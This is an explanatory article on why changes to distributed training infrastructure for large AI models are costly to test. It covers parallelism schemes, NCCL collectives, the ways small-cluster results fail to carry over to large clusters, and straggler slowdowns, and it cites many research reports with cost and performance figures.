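# Why distributed training infrastructure changes are expensive to test

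## How a training job runs on thousands of accelerators, and what a test of it costs

Distributed training means training one AI model on many processors at once. Large models need it because no single chip has enough memory to hold one or enough speed to train one in a useful time. The chips that do the arithmetic are called accelerators, and they are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each server, or node, commonly holds eight of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train the largest version of its Llama 3 language model, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

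Training infrastructure is the layer of software between the model and the chips. It splits the model and its data among the accelerators, moves results between them, saves progress and restarts the job after a failure. Engineers keep changing this layer because even a small gain in speed is worth a lot over a run that costs millions of dollars. Testing a change can be harder than writing it, because the same code can behave differently on 16,000 accelerators than on eight, and an hour on 16,000 is expensive.

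### One training step

Training repeats a cycle called a step, often hundreds of thousands of times. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (Svedas, Watson and colleagues, 2025) divides the step into four stages. In the forward pass, the model takes a batch of examples and makes predictions. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A loss function then combines the errors into one number. In the backward pass, the software works back through the model's layers to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Finally, an optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters. The optimizer also stores running averages for every parameter, which is one reason training needs far more memory than running the finished model.

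On a cluster, the software first divides the batch among copies of the model. Llama 3 used batches of 16 million tokens for most of its training. Meta spread 128 copies of the model across 16,384 GPUs, so each copy occupied 128 GPUs and received about 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each copy ran the forward and backward passes on its own sequences and computed its own gradients. Before the next step could begin, the copies had to combine those gradients so that all 128 made the same update and stayed identical.

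In synchronous training, every rank (the worker process that drives one accelerator) must finish a step before any rank starts the next, so one GPU failure can force a restart of the whole job. The GPUs must also all be free at the same time, so a test that needs the full cluster has to wait until every GPU is available. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters where the scheduler allocates all of a job's GPUs together or not at all.

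The job also periodically saves a copy of its training state, called a checkpoint. After a failure, it reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats any steps it had completed since then.

### Ways of dividing the work

A parallelism scheme is a way of dividing the model and its data among ranks. Large jobs combine several schemes. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with 32 GPUs and a batch of 16 samples.

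Data parallelism first places two copies of the model on 16 GPUs each, and each copy takes 8 of the 16 samples. Pipeline parallelism then divides each copy into four stages, each a group of GPUs holding a consecutive quarter of the layers. The 8 samples enter the pipeline as four micro-batches of two, so the first stage can start on the next micro-batch while the second stage works on the previous one. Within each stage, tensor parallelism divides every layer among four GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, and the four must combine their parts to get the full output. The total number of GPUs is the product of the three degrees of parallelism, 2 × 4 × 4 = 32.

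Pipelines waste time at both ends of a step. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it, and some stages run out of work before the step is over. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. Meta gives its size, relative to the useful work, as

(p − 1) / (v × m)

where p is the number of pipeline ranks, m the number of micro-batches and v the number of separate pieces of the model on each pipeline rank. With four ranks, four micro-batches and one piece each, the ratio is 3/4, so the GPUs idle for three seconds for every four that they work. With 32 micro-batches it drops to 3/32, or about 9%. But more micro-batches require either a bigger batch, which affects how the model learns, or smaller micro-batches, which can use the chips less efficiently. None of these numbers can move alone.

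Two further schemes handle particular kinds of model. Context parallelism divides a long sequence. With two ranks, Meta's version cuts the sequence into four chunks and gives the first and fourth to one rank and the second and third to the other. This balances the load, because later tokens have more preceding text to take into account. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If eight GPUs hold one expert each, a token's data must travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results must travel back. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token.

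The choice among these schemes can change the cost of a run by hundreds of thousands of dollars. *HyDra* (2026) reports on a production run with 2,048 GPUs in which three methods of context parallelism gave average step times of 25.2, 19.9 and 15.9 seconds. At $2 per GPU per hour, the run would have cost $1.71 million with the slowest method and $1.08 million with the fastest.

### How the ranks exchange data

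Neighbouring pipeline stages send data directly to each other. Most other exchanges are collective operations, which involve a whole group of ranks. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats four of these operations as core.

| Collective operation | What each rank has at the end | Where jobs use it |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | The sum of all ranks' values, in full | Data parallelism (gradients), tensor parallelism (partial results) |
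| Reduce-scatter | One slice of that sum | Data parallelism with divided storage |
| All-gather | All ranks' slices, put together | Data parallelism with divided storage, some forms of tensor and context parallelism |
| All-to-all | A different piece of data from every other rank | Expert parallelism |

If four ranks hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, an all-reduce leaves each with 10. The "divided storage" in the table is a common way to save memory. Each rank keeps one slice of the optimizer state, instead of every copy of the model keeping all of it. The job then replaces the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter before the update and an all-gather after it.

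These exchanges take up a good part of each step. Song and colleagues cite measurements on a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, where collectives took 17% of the step on 8 GPUs and 43% on 32. Some of this time can overlap with computation, because the GPUs can keep calculating while the data travels, so a faster collective does not always make a faster step. An engineer therefore has to time the whole step, not just the collective.

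### Two measures of efficiency

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate used for useful model computation. A training step takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 405 billion parameters and 16 million tokens per step, Llama 3 needed about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. Split across 16,384 GPUs, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations each. Meta used NVIDIA H100s, which have a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format it used, so a step at peak would take 2.4 seconds. Meta reached an MFU of 41%, which implies that a step took just under six seconds.

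Meta had reached 43% on half as many GPUs. It says the figure dropped because the total batch stayed the same while the number of copies of the model doubled, leaving each copy fewer sequences to work on. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with a different model, which had 175 billion parameters. That was 1.34 times the figure for Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training software.

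MFU describes a job while it runs. The effective training time ratio (ETTR) shows how much of the time it runs productively: it is productive training time divided by the wall-clock time of the job. Kokolis and colleagues subtract the time spent on repeating steps since the last checkpoint, on restarting and on writing checkpoints. They also count time in the scheduler's queue as lost. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) puts a closely related measure into a formula:

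effective training time = 1 − (time to start + number of failures × time to recover) / total time

If a ten-day job takes half an hour to start and then fails 20 times, losing half an hour each time, it loses 10.5 of its 240 hours and spends about 96% of its time training. For Llama 3, that share stayed above 90%.

### Four kinds of change

Most of the work on training infrastructure goes into parallelism schemes, communication tuning, checkpointing and fault tolerance.

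A change to the parallelism scheme can introduce a new method, as in *HyDra*, or only change the degrees of existing ones. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists a 174.2% improvement over its baseline after a switch to 8-way expert and 16-way pipeline parallelism. Training of that model began on 1,024 GPUs and later moved to 1,536. The network had limited the baseline, so the figure doesn't indicate what others should expect. Communication tuning changes how the collectives run, for instance the route that data takes or the size of the pieces, without changing how the work is divided. Song and colleagues credit one automatic tuner, AutoCCL, with training speedups of 1.07 to 1.32 times. Both kinds of change aim to shorten each step and so raise MFU.

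Checkpointing and fault tolerance mainly affect ETTR. Engineers can change how often a job saves, where it saves and whether training pauses during a save. Fault-tolerance software detects a failure, removes the bad node and restarts the job. In one ByteDance run of several weeks, this software recovered the job more than 100 times.

A few dozen steps can show whether a new parallelism scheme is faster, but a test of checkpointing must include at least one save and one reload, and a test of fault tolerance must include a failure.

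### The price of a test

The basic cost of a test is a product:

GPU-hours = accelerators × hours × repetitions

A 30-minute test takes 4 GPU-hours on one node of 8 GPUs and 8,192 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs. At Llama 3's pace, a job would run about 300 steps in that time, minus the steps lost while it starts up.

| Test | Accelerators | Duration | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
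| Timing code for a single chip | 1 | 10 seconds | 0.003 | about half a cent |
| One node | 8 | 30 minutes | 4 | $8 |
| A mid-sized cluster | 2,048 | 30 minutes | 1,024 | $2,048 |
| A very large cluster | 16,384 | 30 minutes | 8,192 | $16,384 |

Two dollars per GPU-hour is a conventional price. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it for DeepSeek-V3, whose official training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million. That price is somewhat low for 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an H100 at $2.82, which would bring the largest test to about $23,100. Cluster owners pay no rent, but a test takes GPU time from other work, and Meta's two research clusters were already more than 80% busy.

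The top row of the table covers a change to a kernel, a small program, such as a matrix multiplication, that runs on one accelerator. Many kernels finish within a millisecond, so one GPU can run the old and new versions thousands of times in ten seconds. The 30-minute test on 16,384 GPUs uses about three million times as many GPU-hours.

Still, $16,384 is small next to the cost of a frontier training run, and a single test can easily pay for itself. Testing each of the three methods in *HyDra* for half an hour on 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $6,100 in total, roughly a hundredth of the $632,000 that the best method saved over the worst. Repeating a test multiplies its cost, but one run of each version may not be enough to measure a small improvement. Meta saw Llama 3's throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day because GPUs slow down slightly in the midday heat. That variation could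 hide a 1% improvement. Running the old and new versions three times each on 16,384 GPUs costs about $98,000.

Kang and colleagues count thousands of feasible combinations of parallelism degrees and batch sizes even on a moderately large cluster. Testing a thousand of them for half an hour each on 16,384 GPUs would take 8.2 million GPU-hours, almost three times the whole official training of DeepSeek-V3. Dong and colleagues call choosing among configurations by real training runs prohibitively expensive at scale.

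Small clusters can handle some of the testing. Eight GPUs are enough to combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism as 2 × 2 × 2, and *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 16 to add context parallelism. Tests at this scale will catch many simple bugs for a few dollars. They give much less certainty about whether a change will also be faster on 16,384 GPUs or survive a failure there.

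Suppose an AI agent can write a plausible change to the infrastructure every ten minutes. If testing each change takes half an hour on 16,384 GPUs, keeping up would require three such clusters running continuously, at about $98,000 an hour. If each test needs only one node, the cost is $48 an hour. So once code is quick to write, whether testing limits how fast the infrastructure can change depends largely on how much engineers can learn about a large cluster from a small test.

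## Why parallelism and communication settings that win on a small cluster can lose on a large one

A small test misleads when different things limit speed on the test cluster and in production. On the eight GPUs of a single node, arithmetic usually takes up most of the step, and data travels over short, fast links. On thousands of GPUs, each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic or less, but messages pass through more ranks and more of the network. The growth in communication that Song and colleagues cite for GPT-3 occurred between only 8 and 32 GPUs. An engineer who speeds up the arithmetic on a small cluster may therefore gain little speed on a large one.

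A job's recipe is the full set of settings that decides how it runs on its hardware. According to *ATTUNE* (2026), which presents an automatic tuner, the best recipe depends on the model, the GPUs and the workload. The number of GPUs matters too. *MoFa* (2025) describes a performance model that searches for the best settings for Llama 3 405B separately at 64, 2,048 and 8,192 GPUs.

### How the time of an all-reduce grows

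A common way to run an all-reduce is to arrange the ranks in a ring. With N ranks, each one cuts its data into N slices. In every round, each rank sends one slice to the next rank and adds the slice it receives to its own. After N − 1 rounds, each rank holds one slice of the finished sum. Another N − 1 rounds pass the finished slices along until every rank has all of them. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives the total time as

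2(N − 1)α + 2((N − 1)/N) · S/B

where N is the number of ranks in the ring, S the amount of data on each rank in bytes, and B the bandwidth between neighbours in bytes per second. The symbol α stands for the fixed delay of each message, however short the message is.

The first term is the total delay of 2(N − 1) rounds, which grows linearly with N. The second is the time spent transferring the data. Adding ranks increases the number of rounds but shrinks the slice sent in each, so this term levels off at 2S/B.

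The table uses 1 GB of data, a bandwidth of 50 GB/s and a delay of 10 microseconds (µs). Its last column shows the effect of adding compression that halves the data but makes each message start 2 µs later.

| Ranks | Delay term | Bandwidth term | Total | Total with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.3 ms | 39.4 ms | 40.6 ms | 21.2 ms |
| 1,024 | 20.5 ms | 40.0 ms | 60.4 ms | 44.5 ms |
| 2,048 | 40.9 ms | 40.0 ms | 80.9 ms | 69.1 ms |
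| 16,384 | 327.7 ms | 40.0 ms | 367.7 ms | 413.2 ms |

The compression makes the all-reduce almost twice as fast at 64 ranks but 12% slower at 16,384, because the slices get smaller as ranks are added. With 64 ranks, a slice is about 16 MB and takes 0.3 ms to send, so a startup delay of a few microseconds makes little difference. With 16,384 ranks, a slice is 61 KB and takes 1.2 µs to send, so the ranks spend nearly all their time waiting for messages to start. The sending time and the startup delay are equal at about 2,000 ranks, so a test on 1,024 GPUs would still favour the compression.

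N counts only the ranks in one collective, which may be far fewer than the job has. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs held 128 copies of the model, so each GPU had to combine its gradients with only 127 others. A ring of 128 ranks has a delay term of 2.5 ms. The 330 ms delay in the bottom row applies only if a job runs one ring through the whole cluster.

Other algorithms need fewer rounds. In recursive doubling, each rank exchanges data with a partner one place away, then two places, then four, and so on. *SHORTCUT* (2025) gives the algorithm's time as the same bandwidth term plus a delay of 2(log₂N)α. For 16,384 ranks, that means 28 rounds instead of 32,766, and the total drops from 368 ms to about 40 ms. For 64 ranks, the saving is about 1 ms, which is 3% of the collective's time and even less of the whole step's. The usual variation in speed could easily hide a gain this small in a small test.

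The small test might even favour the ring. *SpCCL* (2026) reports that a ring beat a tree algorithm, which also needs few rounds, for both 50 MiB and 512 MiB of data. It attributes the ring's good results in earlier studies to effective pipelining and use of bandwidth, which the formula leaves out. Measurements on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, do fit the formula's prediction for larger clusters. *Aurora* (2025) reports that a ring took longer to all-reduce 1 GB as the number of nodes rose, while Rabenseifner's algorithm, which needs far fewer rounds, took about the same time throughout.

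### The same command can run different code

Engineers usually let the communication library choose the algorithm for an all-reduce. On NVIDIA GPUs, that library is NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library. *NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCCL estimates how long each available option would take, based on the type of collective, the number of ranks and the message size, and picks the fastest. The same training code may therefore run a ring all-reduce on a test cluster and a tree all-reduce in production, in which case the engineer hasn't tested the algorithm that the production job uses.

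Forcing NCCL to use a particular algorithm solves only part of the problem. *Snoopie* (2026), which presents a tool for visualizing communication between GPUs, shows that NCCL's tree becomes a chain on a single node, with each GPU passing data to the next and no branching. A one-node test of the tree therefore doesn't show how its branches behave across a network.

NCCL also has several protocols, which are ways of packing and synchronizing data. LL and LL128 are designed for low delay, while Simple sends larger pieces and synchronizes less often. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) reports that LL128 did well inside a node at every message size, but that both low-delay protocols were much slower than Simple across 16 nodes with messages of around a gigabyte. An engineer who tested on one node could reasonably choose LL128 for everything, and large messages would then be much slower on 16 nodes than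 they would be with Simple.

*Demystifying NCCL* recommends leaving the choice to NCCL in most cases. Shteingart and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, checked how well that goes. They measured every option on 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes with H100 GPUs, forcing NCCL to use each in turn, and compared the results with the choices of NCCL's cost model. The model picked the fastest option about 80% of the time. In a set of 154 cases, nearly all on 16 or 32 nodes, 19 of its choices cost more than 10% extra time, and two more than doubled the time. In all 19, the fastest option changed at a different message size than the model predicted. (Forcing an option can itself change its speed, so ordinary NCCL may not lose exactly this much.)

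They also tested whether measurements from small clusters could correct these mistakes. A statistical model trained on data from 4 and 8 nodes reduced the 19 bad choices to 7, but its worst 1% of cases still lost at least 27%. When they added data from 16 nodes and tested on 32, the average loss fell to 0.5%, and the worst 1% of cases lost at least 7%. So predicting for a cluster twice as large was fairly safe, at least at this size. For messages below 1 MiB, NCCL's cost model chose the fastest option in every test case on H100s, but it made some mistakes on the newer GB200 systems.

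### When the best parallelism scheme changes

The parallelism scheme determines which ranks communicate with each other, and therefore how large N is in each collective. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured the effect on up to 2,048 H100s. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). FSDP splits the gradients and parameters across GPUs as well as the optimizer state, so each GPU must collect a layer's missing parameters with an all-gather before it can use that layer.

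Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at two examples per GPU as they added GPUs. Each GPU's computation took the same time, but the all-gathers and reduce-scatters took longer. Up to 128 GPUs, most of this communication could run during the computation. Beyond that, GPUs had to wait for data. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, while power draw per GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts.

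Fernandez and colleagues found that adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs raised throughput by 52.6%. Earlier advice had been to split the model as little as memory allows, because tensor parallelism adds communication inside every layer. If the model fits without it, that communication only slows training on a small cluster. On a large cluster, tensor parallelism also makes the data-parallel groups smaller. With 4-way tensor parallelism, 2,048 GPUs form groups of 512 for the all-gather, so a ring needs only a quarter as many rounds. Pipeline parallelism had the same effect. Both methods stopped helping when a group spanned more than one eight-GPU node and had to use the slower links between nodes.

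An engineer who compared the two recipes on 64 GPUs would probably have chosen plain FSDP, and would have been right at that scale. Two half-hour runs on 2,048 GPUs would have shown that the other recipe was faster there, and would have cost about $4,100 at $2 per GPU-hour. A 53% gain is easy to detect. It is more expensive to find out which of the many possible recipes deserve such a run.

Even a large test's results may not hold on the next generation of chips. With the best parallelism scheme for each chip, Fernandez and colleagues reached an MFU of about 60% on A100s but only 41% on the faster H100s. The H100 more than tripled the arithmetic rate, while the bandwidth between GPUs in a node rose by only half. Arithmetic finished sooner, which left less time to hide communication. Settings that are well balanced on one generation can therefore leave GPUs waiting on the network on the next,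 even with the same number of GPUs.

*A.X K1 Technical Report* says that large-scale profiling showed lower throughput than the team had first estimated for its choice of expert parallelism and its network. Efficiency dropped at higher degrees of expert parallelism, and the team had to revise its recipe, settling on a degree of 8.

### Longer distances, slower starts and less memory

The all-reduce formula treats α and B as constants, but both get worse as a cluster spreads out. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes NCCLX, a version of NCCL that Meta developed for its Llama 4 models. NCCLX supports clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, which fill several buildings. Each building is divided into zones, and each zone into racks.

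| Position of the two GPUs | Delay relative to the same rack |
|---|---|
| Different racks, same zone | 7 times |
| Different zones, same building | 15 times |
| Different buildings | 30 times |

Bandwidth is also scarcer between distant GPUs. The links between zones and those between buildings each have only a little over a third of the capacity needed for all GPUs to send at full speed at once. A test inside one zone runs into neither limit. These figures assume healthy hardware, but Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCCL* that links in production clusters rarely all run at peak capacity.

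Long delays change how a library should send data. To keep a 50 GB/s link with a 10 µs delay busy, a sender needs about 500 KB in flight. With 30 times the delay, it needs 15 MB. NCCL's standard method split the data into chunks of 128 to 512 KB, which were too small for Meta's longer links. Larger chunks would have used more GPU memory and added copying work. When Meta instead sent whole messages at once, too much data piled up in the switches. NCCLX now has separate limits for connections within a rack, between racks, between zones and between buildings. An engineer with a single rack could tune only the first of these limits.

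When Meta began training at this scale, NCCL offered only a ring algorithm for all-gather and reduce-scatter, so Meta also had to add recursive doubling and similar methods. It tried different exchange orders and got the best results by starting with the farthest partners. In an all-gather, the amount of data doubles every round, so this order sends the smallest messages over the longest links. In a single rack, where all the links are alike, an engineer would have little reason to prefer one order over another.

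Meta did keep the ring all-reduce for combining gradients across groups of about 4,000 GPUs, where each group trains a full copy of the model. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 groups, so the ring is short. Each GPU also exchanges data with only two neighbours, which helps prevent congestion on the links between buildings.

Altogether, NCCLX cut the time of a Llama 4 training step by up to 12% compared with NCCL. At $2 per GPU-hour, 12% of the cost of running 100,000 GPUs is $24,000 an hour, so changes like these can save enough to pay for a lot of testing.

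Si and colleagues report that careful tuning could improve NCCL's point-to-point transfers in a benchmark, but that some of the settings apply to the whole job and can slow down its other collectives. For example, the chunk size also affects the all-to-all exchange in mixture-of-experts models. A benchmark of one operation can miss this slowdown even if it runs on the full cluster.

Before training can begin, the software has to locate every rank, map the network and set up connections. Some of this work grows with the square of the number of ranks. A quadratic step that takes 5 milliseconds with 1,000 ranks, too little to be worth optimizing, takes 46 seconds with 96,000. Meta's jobs initialized in tens of seconds on fewer than 1,000 GPUs, but initialization with NCCL took more than four minutes on 96,000. The GPUs do no training during that time, so each start used at least 6,400 GPU-hours,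 or $12,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta made initialization up to 11 times faster at 96,000 GPUs by reducing the quadratic steps to linear ones, combining several rounds of messages and no longer repeating the setup for every group of ranks.

Some problems appear only above a certain size. Beyond about 64,000 ranks, so many ranks tried to connect at once that a queue in the operating system overflowed and silently dropped connections. A test with 32,000 ranks could have run without error. Meta found the problem without a full cluster by emulating the GPUs on CPUs.

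Slow starts also make testing more expensive. Jiang and colleagues measured a start-up time of 1,047 seconds for Megatron-LM on 2,048 GPUs and called it a significant obstacle to routine testing. It would leave less than 13 minutes for training in a half-hour test. ByteDance cut the start-up time to 361 seconds by replacing a component that handled requests one at a time. It then removed most of the points where all processes had to wait for each other, which cut the time to under 5 seconds. The improved version started in under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs. A team planning many large tests should probably fix slow starts first.

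Communication also takes up memory. In early Llama 4 experiments, NCCL used about 10 GB of the 80 GB on each H100 GPU. It reserved separate buffers for each of the more than ten groups of ranks that the parallelism schemes created, including buffers the job never used. NCCL also stores a small record for each of the other ranks in a group, and at 100,000 GPUs these records can add up to more than 1 GB. So a recipe that just fits in memory during a test with fewer ranks and fewer groups can run out of memory in production. Meta nearly halved NCCL's memory use, mostly by reserving buffers only when the job needed them.

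### Why a downscaled test is a different job

A downscaled test runs the real training software on fewer GPUs, usually with a smaller model or different settings. Making such a test a faithful miniature of the production job is hard. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties that engineers at Alibaba face.

Suppose one copy of a model occupies 128 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages, but an engineer has only 64 GPUs for a test. Cutting the pipeline to 8 stages would put twice as many layers on each GPU and might exceed its memory, so the engineer also removes half the layers. Each GPU then has its usual load, but the pipeline is shorter. With 16 micro-batches and one piece of the model per stage, Meta's formula for the pipeline bubble gives idle time equal to 15/16 of the useful work in production and 7/16 in the test.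 The test therefore has less than half as much idle time for a new pipeline schedule to remove.

The engineer could instead keep the full pipeline and reduce everything else. Jia and colleagues give the example of an engineer studying communication between two middle stages. With fewer GPUs, the other kinds of parallelism have to shrink, and the batch usually shrinks with them. If the batch is smaller than the number of pieces of the model on each pipeline rank, there are too few micro-batches to fill the pipeline. The software then needs special handling for a situation that never arises in production.

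A small-scale test can also mislead about offloading. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later. Offloading frees GPU memory by moving some of them to the node's main memory and bringing them back in time. Whether this helps depends on how much memory the job is short of and whether the transfers interfere with computation and other communication. A downscaled job has a different workload on each GPU, a different memory layout and a different pipeline schedule. Jia and colleagues warn that the benefit it shows for offloading no longer matches production. If the smaller model leaves plenty of memory free, offloading will look unnecessary, although the full model may not fit without it.

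Removing ranks can also remove the problem the engineer is looking for. For instance, if the test has only one copy of the model, no copy waits for a slower one.

Batch size alone can change how well a system appears to scale. When Jiang and colleagues tested ByteDance's software with a batch that grew along with the number of GPUs, MFU stayed at about 54% from 2,240 to 11,200 GPUs. In a second test, with a different model and the batch fixed at 6,144 sequences, MFU fell from 59.1% on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% on 12,288. They call the second test more realistic, because a batch can't grow indefinitely without harming how the model learns. Fernandez and colleagues saw a much steeper drop with a fixed batch of only 32 examples, from 40% on 2 nodes to less than 15% on 32 nodes. This loss won't show up in a small test that gives each GPU more work than it will have in production.

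### Which settings carry over

Results from small runs are most dependable for work inside one GPU. A matrix multiplication takes about the same time whether the job has 8 GPUs or 8,000, if the matrices are the same size. To keep them the same size, the small run needs to use the production micro-batch size, sequence length and degree of tensor parallelism.

*Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) describes a method that times the real computations on 8 GPUs and calculates the speed of a larger job from those timings. The prediction was 1.9% below the measured speed for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters on 256 GPUs, and 4.7% below for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs. These predictions are accurate enough to rule out a bad recipe, but many worthwhile improvements are smaller than 4.7%. The large runs also covered only the recipe the method chose for each model, so they don't show whether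 another would have been faster. Even 1,024 GPUs is a modest size, and in the all-reduce example the delay term at that size is only half as large as the bandwidth term.

Settings that depend on the layout of a node also carry over fairly well. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a language model, on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. The team fixed tensor parallelism at 4 to match the number of GPUs in each node, and adjusted data and pipeline parallelism for each phase of training. A small test can mainly show that tensor parallelism shouldn't extend beyond the node. Up to that limit, the best degree may still change with scale, as it did for Fernandez and colleagues.

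The test cluster must hold at least one complete group of the ranks that communicate most often. For their emulator, Jia and colleagues set this minimum at one full tensor-parallel or expert-parallel group, whichever is larger, because the ranks in such a group exchange data in every layer. With 16-way expert parallelism, the minimum is two nodes of eight GPUs each.

The effect of adding more copies of a small model is often predictable too. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that throughput grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 128. These runs used data parallelism without splitting the model, so the software could overlap much of the communication with the backward pass. Efficiency fell with larger models on the same 128 nodes, because they left less memory for the batch. The near-proportional scaling therefore applies to models that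 fit comfortably on one GPU, which few frontier models do.

Some communication improvements help as much or more on a large cluster. Jiang and colleagues added their optimizations one by one on 256 GPUs. Overlapping communication with computation raised MFU by 6.2 percentage points, and faster GPU operations raised it by another 1.7. With all the changes, ByteDance's software ran 1.23 times as fast as Megatron-LM on 256 GPUs and 1.34 times as fast on 12,288, so the small test underestimated the gain. Overlap should help more when there is more communication to hide. But ByteDance didn't repeat the breakdown on the larger cluster, so one of the changes could have stopped helping there even though the total gain grew.

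## How one slow machine delays the whole job

The calculations so far treated GPUs of the same type as equally fast. In practice, speed varies from one GPU to another and from minute to minute. A synchronous step takes as long as its slowest rank, so if 2,047 nodes are ready after six seconds and one takes nine, the step takes nine seconds. Engineers call the slow node a straggler.

The delay spreads through the collectives, where ranks that arrive early wait for the last one. One slow GPU holds up its tensor-parallel group, which holds up its pipeline. The other copies of the model then wait for that pipeline's gradients.

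### The arithmetic of the slowest rank

Suppose each node has a small chance p of being slow in any given step, regardless of what the other nodes do. The chance that at least one of n nodes is slow is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.1%. Its last column assumes that a slow node takes 50% longer than usual.

| Nodes | GPUs | Steps with at least one slow node | Increase in average step time |
|---|---|---|---|
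| 16 | 128 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 12% | 6% |
| 512 | 4,096 | 40% | 20% |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 87% | 44% |

A fix for this problem would shorten the average step by 0.8% on 16 nodes and by 30% on 2,048. An engineer who tested it on 16 nodes could reasonably decide it wasn't worth adopting.

Rarer problems may not show up in a small test. If each node is slow once in 100,000 steps, a 300-step test on 16 nodes has about a 5% chance of including a slow step. On 2,048 nodes, the same test would include about six.

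Ranks also wait for each other when nothing is wrong. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, profiled about 300,000 collectives in jobs on four or eight identical GPUs. With eight GPUs, ranks could spend nearly 40% of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting for the slowest rank, which kept changing. Devraj and colleagues traced 78% of the waiting to matrix multiplications, which took slightly different times on different GPUs even though each GPU did the same work. Locking the GPUs' clock speeds reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14%.

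This everyday variation is fairly predictable. Devraj and colleagues estimate that the wait grows at least with the logarithm of the number of GPUs, so each doubling adds a similar amount. A model they fitted to a 4-GPU run predicted the variation in computing time on 128 GPUs well. A small test can therefore help predict ordinary variation on a larger cluster, but it is much less useful for predicting rare, severe slowdowns.

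On very large jobs, step times vary widely. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta run on more than 64,000 GPUs with a median step time of 19.3 seconds. One step in 20 took less than 17.6 seconds, and one in 20 took more than 21.6. Compared with a job on 16,000 GPUs, the standard deviation was twice as large for computation and almost three times as large for communication. These were separate production jobs, so size may not explain the whole difference.

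### ByteDance's what-if study

In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used simulation to estimate how much time stragglers add to training, because nobody can rerun months of training without stragglers to measure the difference. They analyzed 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from January to May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs.

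ByteDance's profiler had recorded the start and end of the main operations in about a tenth of the steps. Lin and colleagues grouped operations that should take the same amount of time, such as the forward passes of all micro-batches. They replaced each computation time with its group's mean and each data-transfer time, excluding any wait for other ranks, with its group's median. They then rebuilt the job's timeline, starting each operation as soon as the operations it depended on had finished.

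If two copies of the model take 4 and 6 seconds to compute their gradients, the job must wait 6 seconds before it can combine them. If both took the mean time, it would wait 5 seconds. The slowdown is 6/5 = 1.2, and the job wastes 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%, of its GPU-hours. Because the baseline is the mean, an uneven division of work also counts as a slowdown, even if every machine is healthy.

Lin and colleagues found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than they would have been without stragglers. Across all the jobs, stragglers wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours. To check their simulator, they slowed one worker in a test job by three different amounts. The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long as normal, and the simulator estimated 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

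Faulty machines explained few of the slow jobs. The slowest 3% of workers accounted for more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of them. But those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for slow jobs on average.

A more common cause was the last pipeline stage, which accounted for at least half of the slowdown in 39.3% of jobs. This stage also computes the loss, which in one test took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. If every stage has the same number of layers, the others wait for the last one. Moving layers by hand made one job 9.9% faster, but the last stage's forward pass still took 1.55 times as long as the others'.

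Uneven sequence lengths affected 21.4% of jobs. ByteDance's software filled each micro-batch up to a fixed number of tokens, but the computation needed for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, grows with the square of the sequence length. One sequence of 32,000 tokens therefore needs 32 times as much attention computation as 32 sequences of 1,000. Spreading the long sequences more evenly raised one job's throughput by 23.9%.

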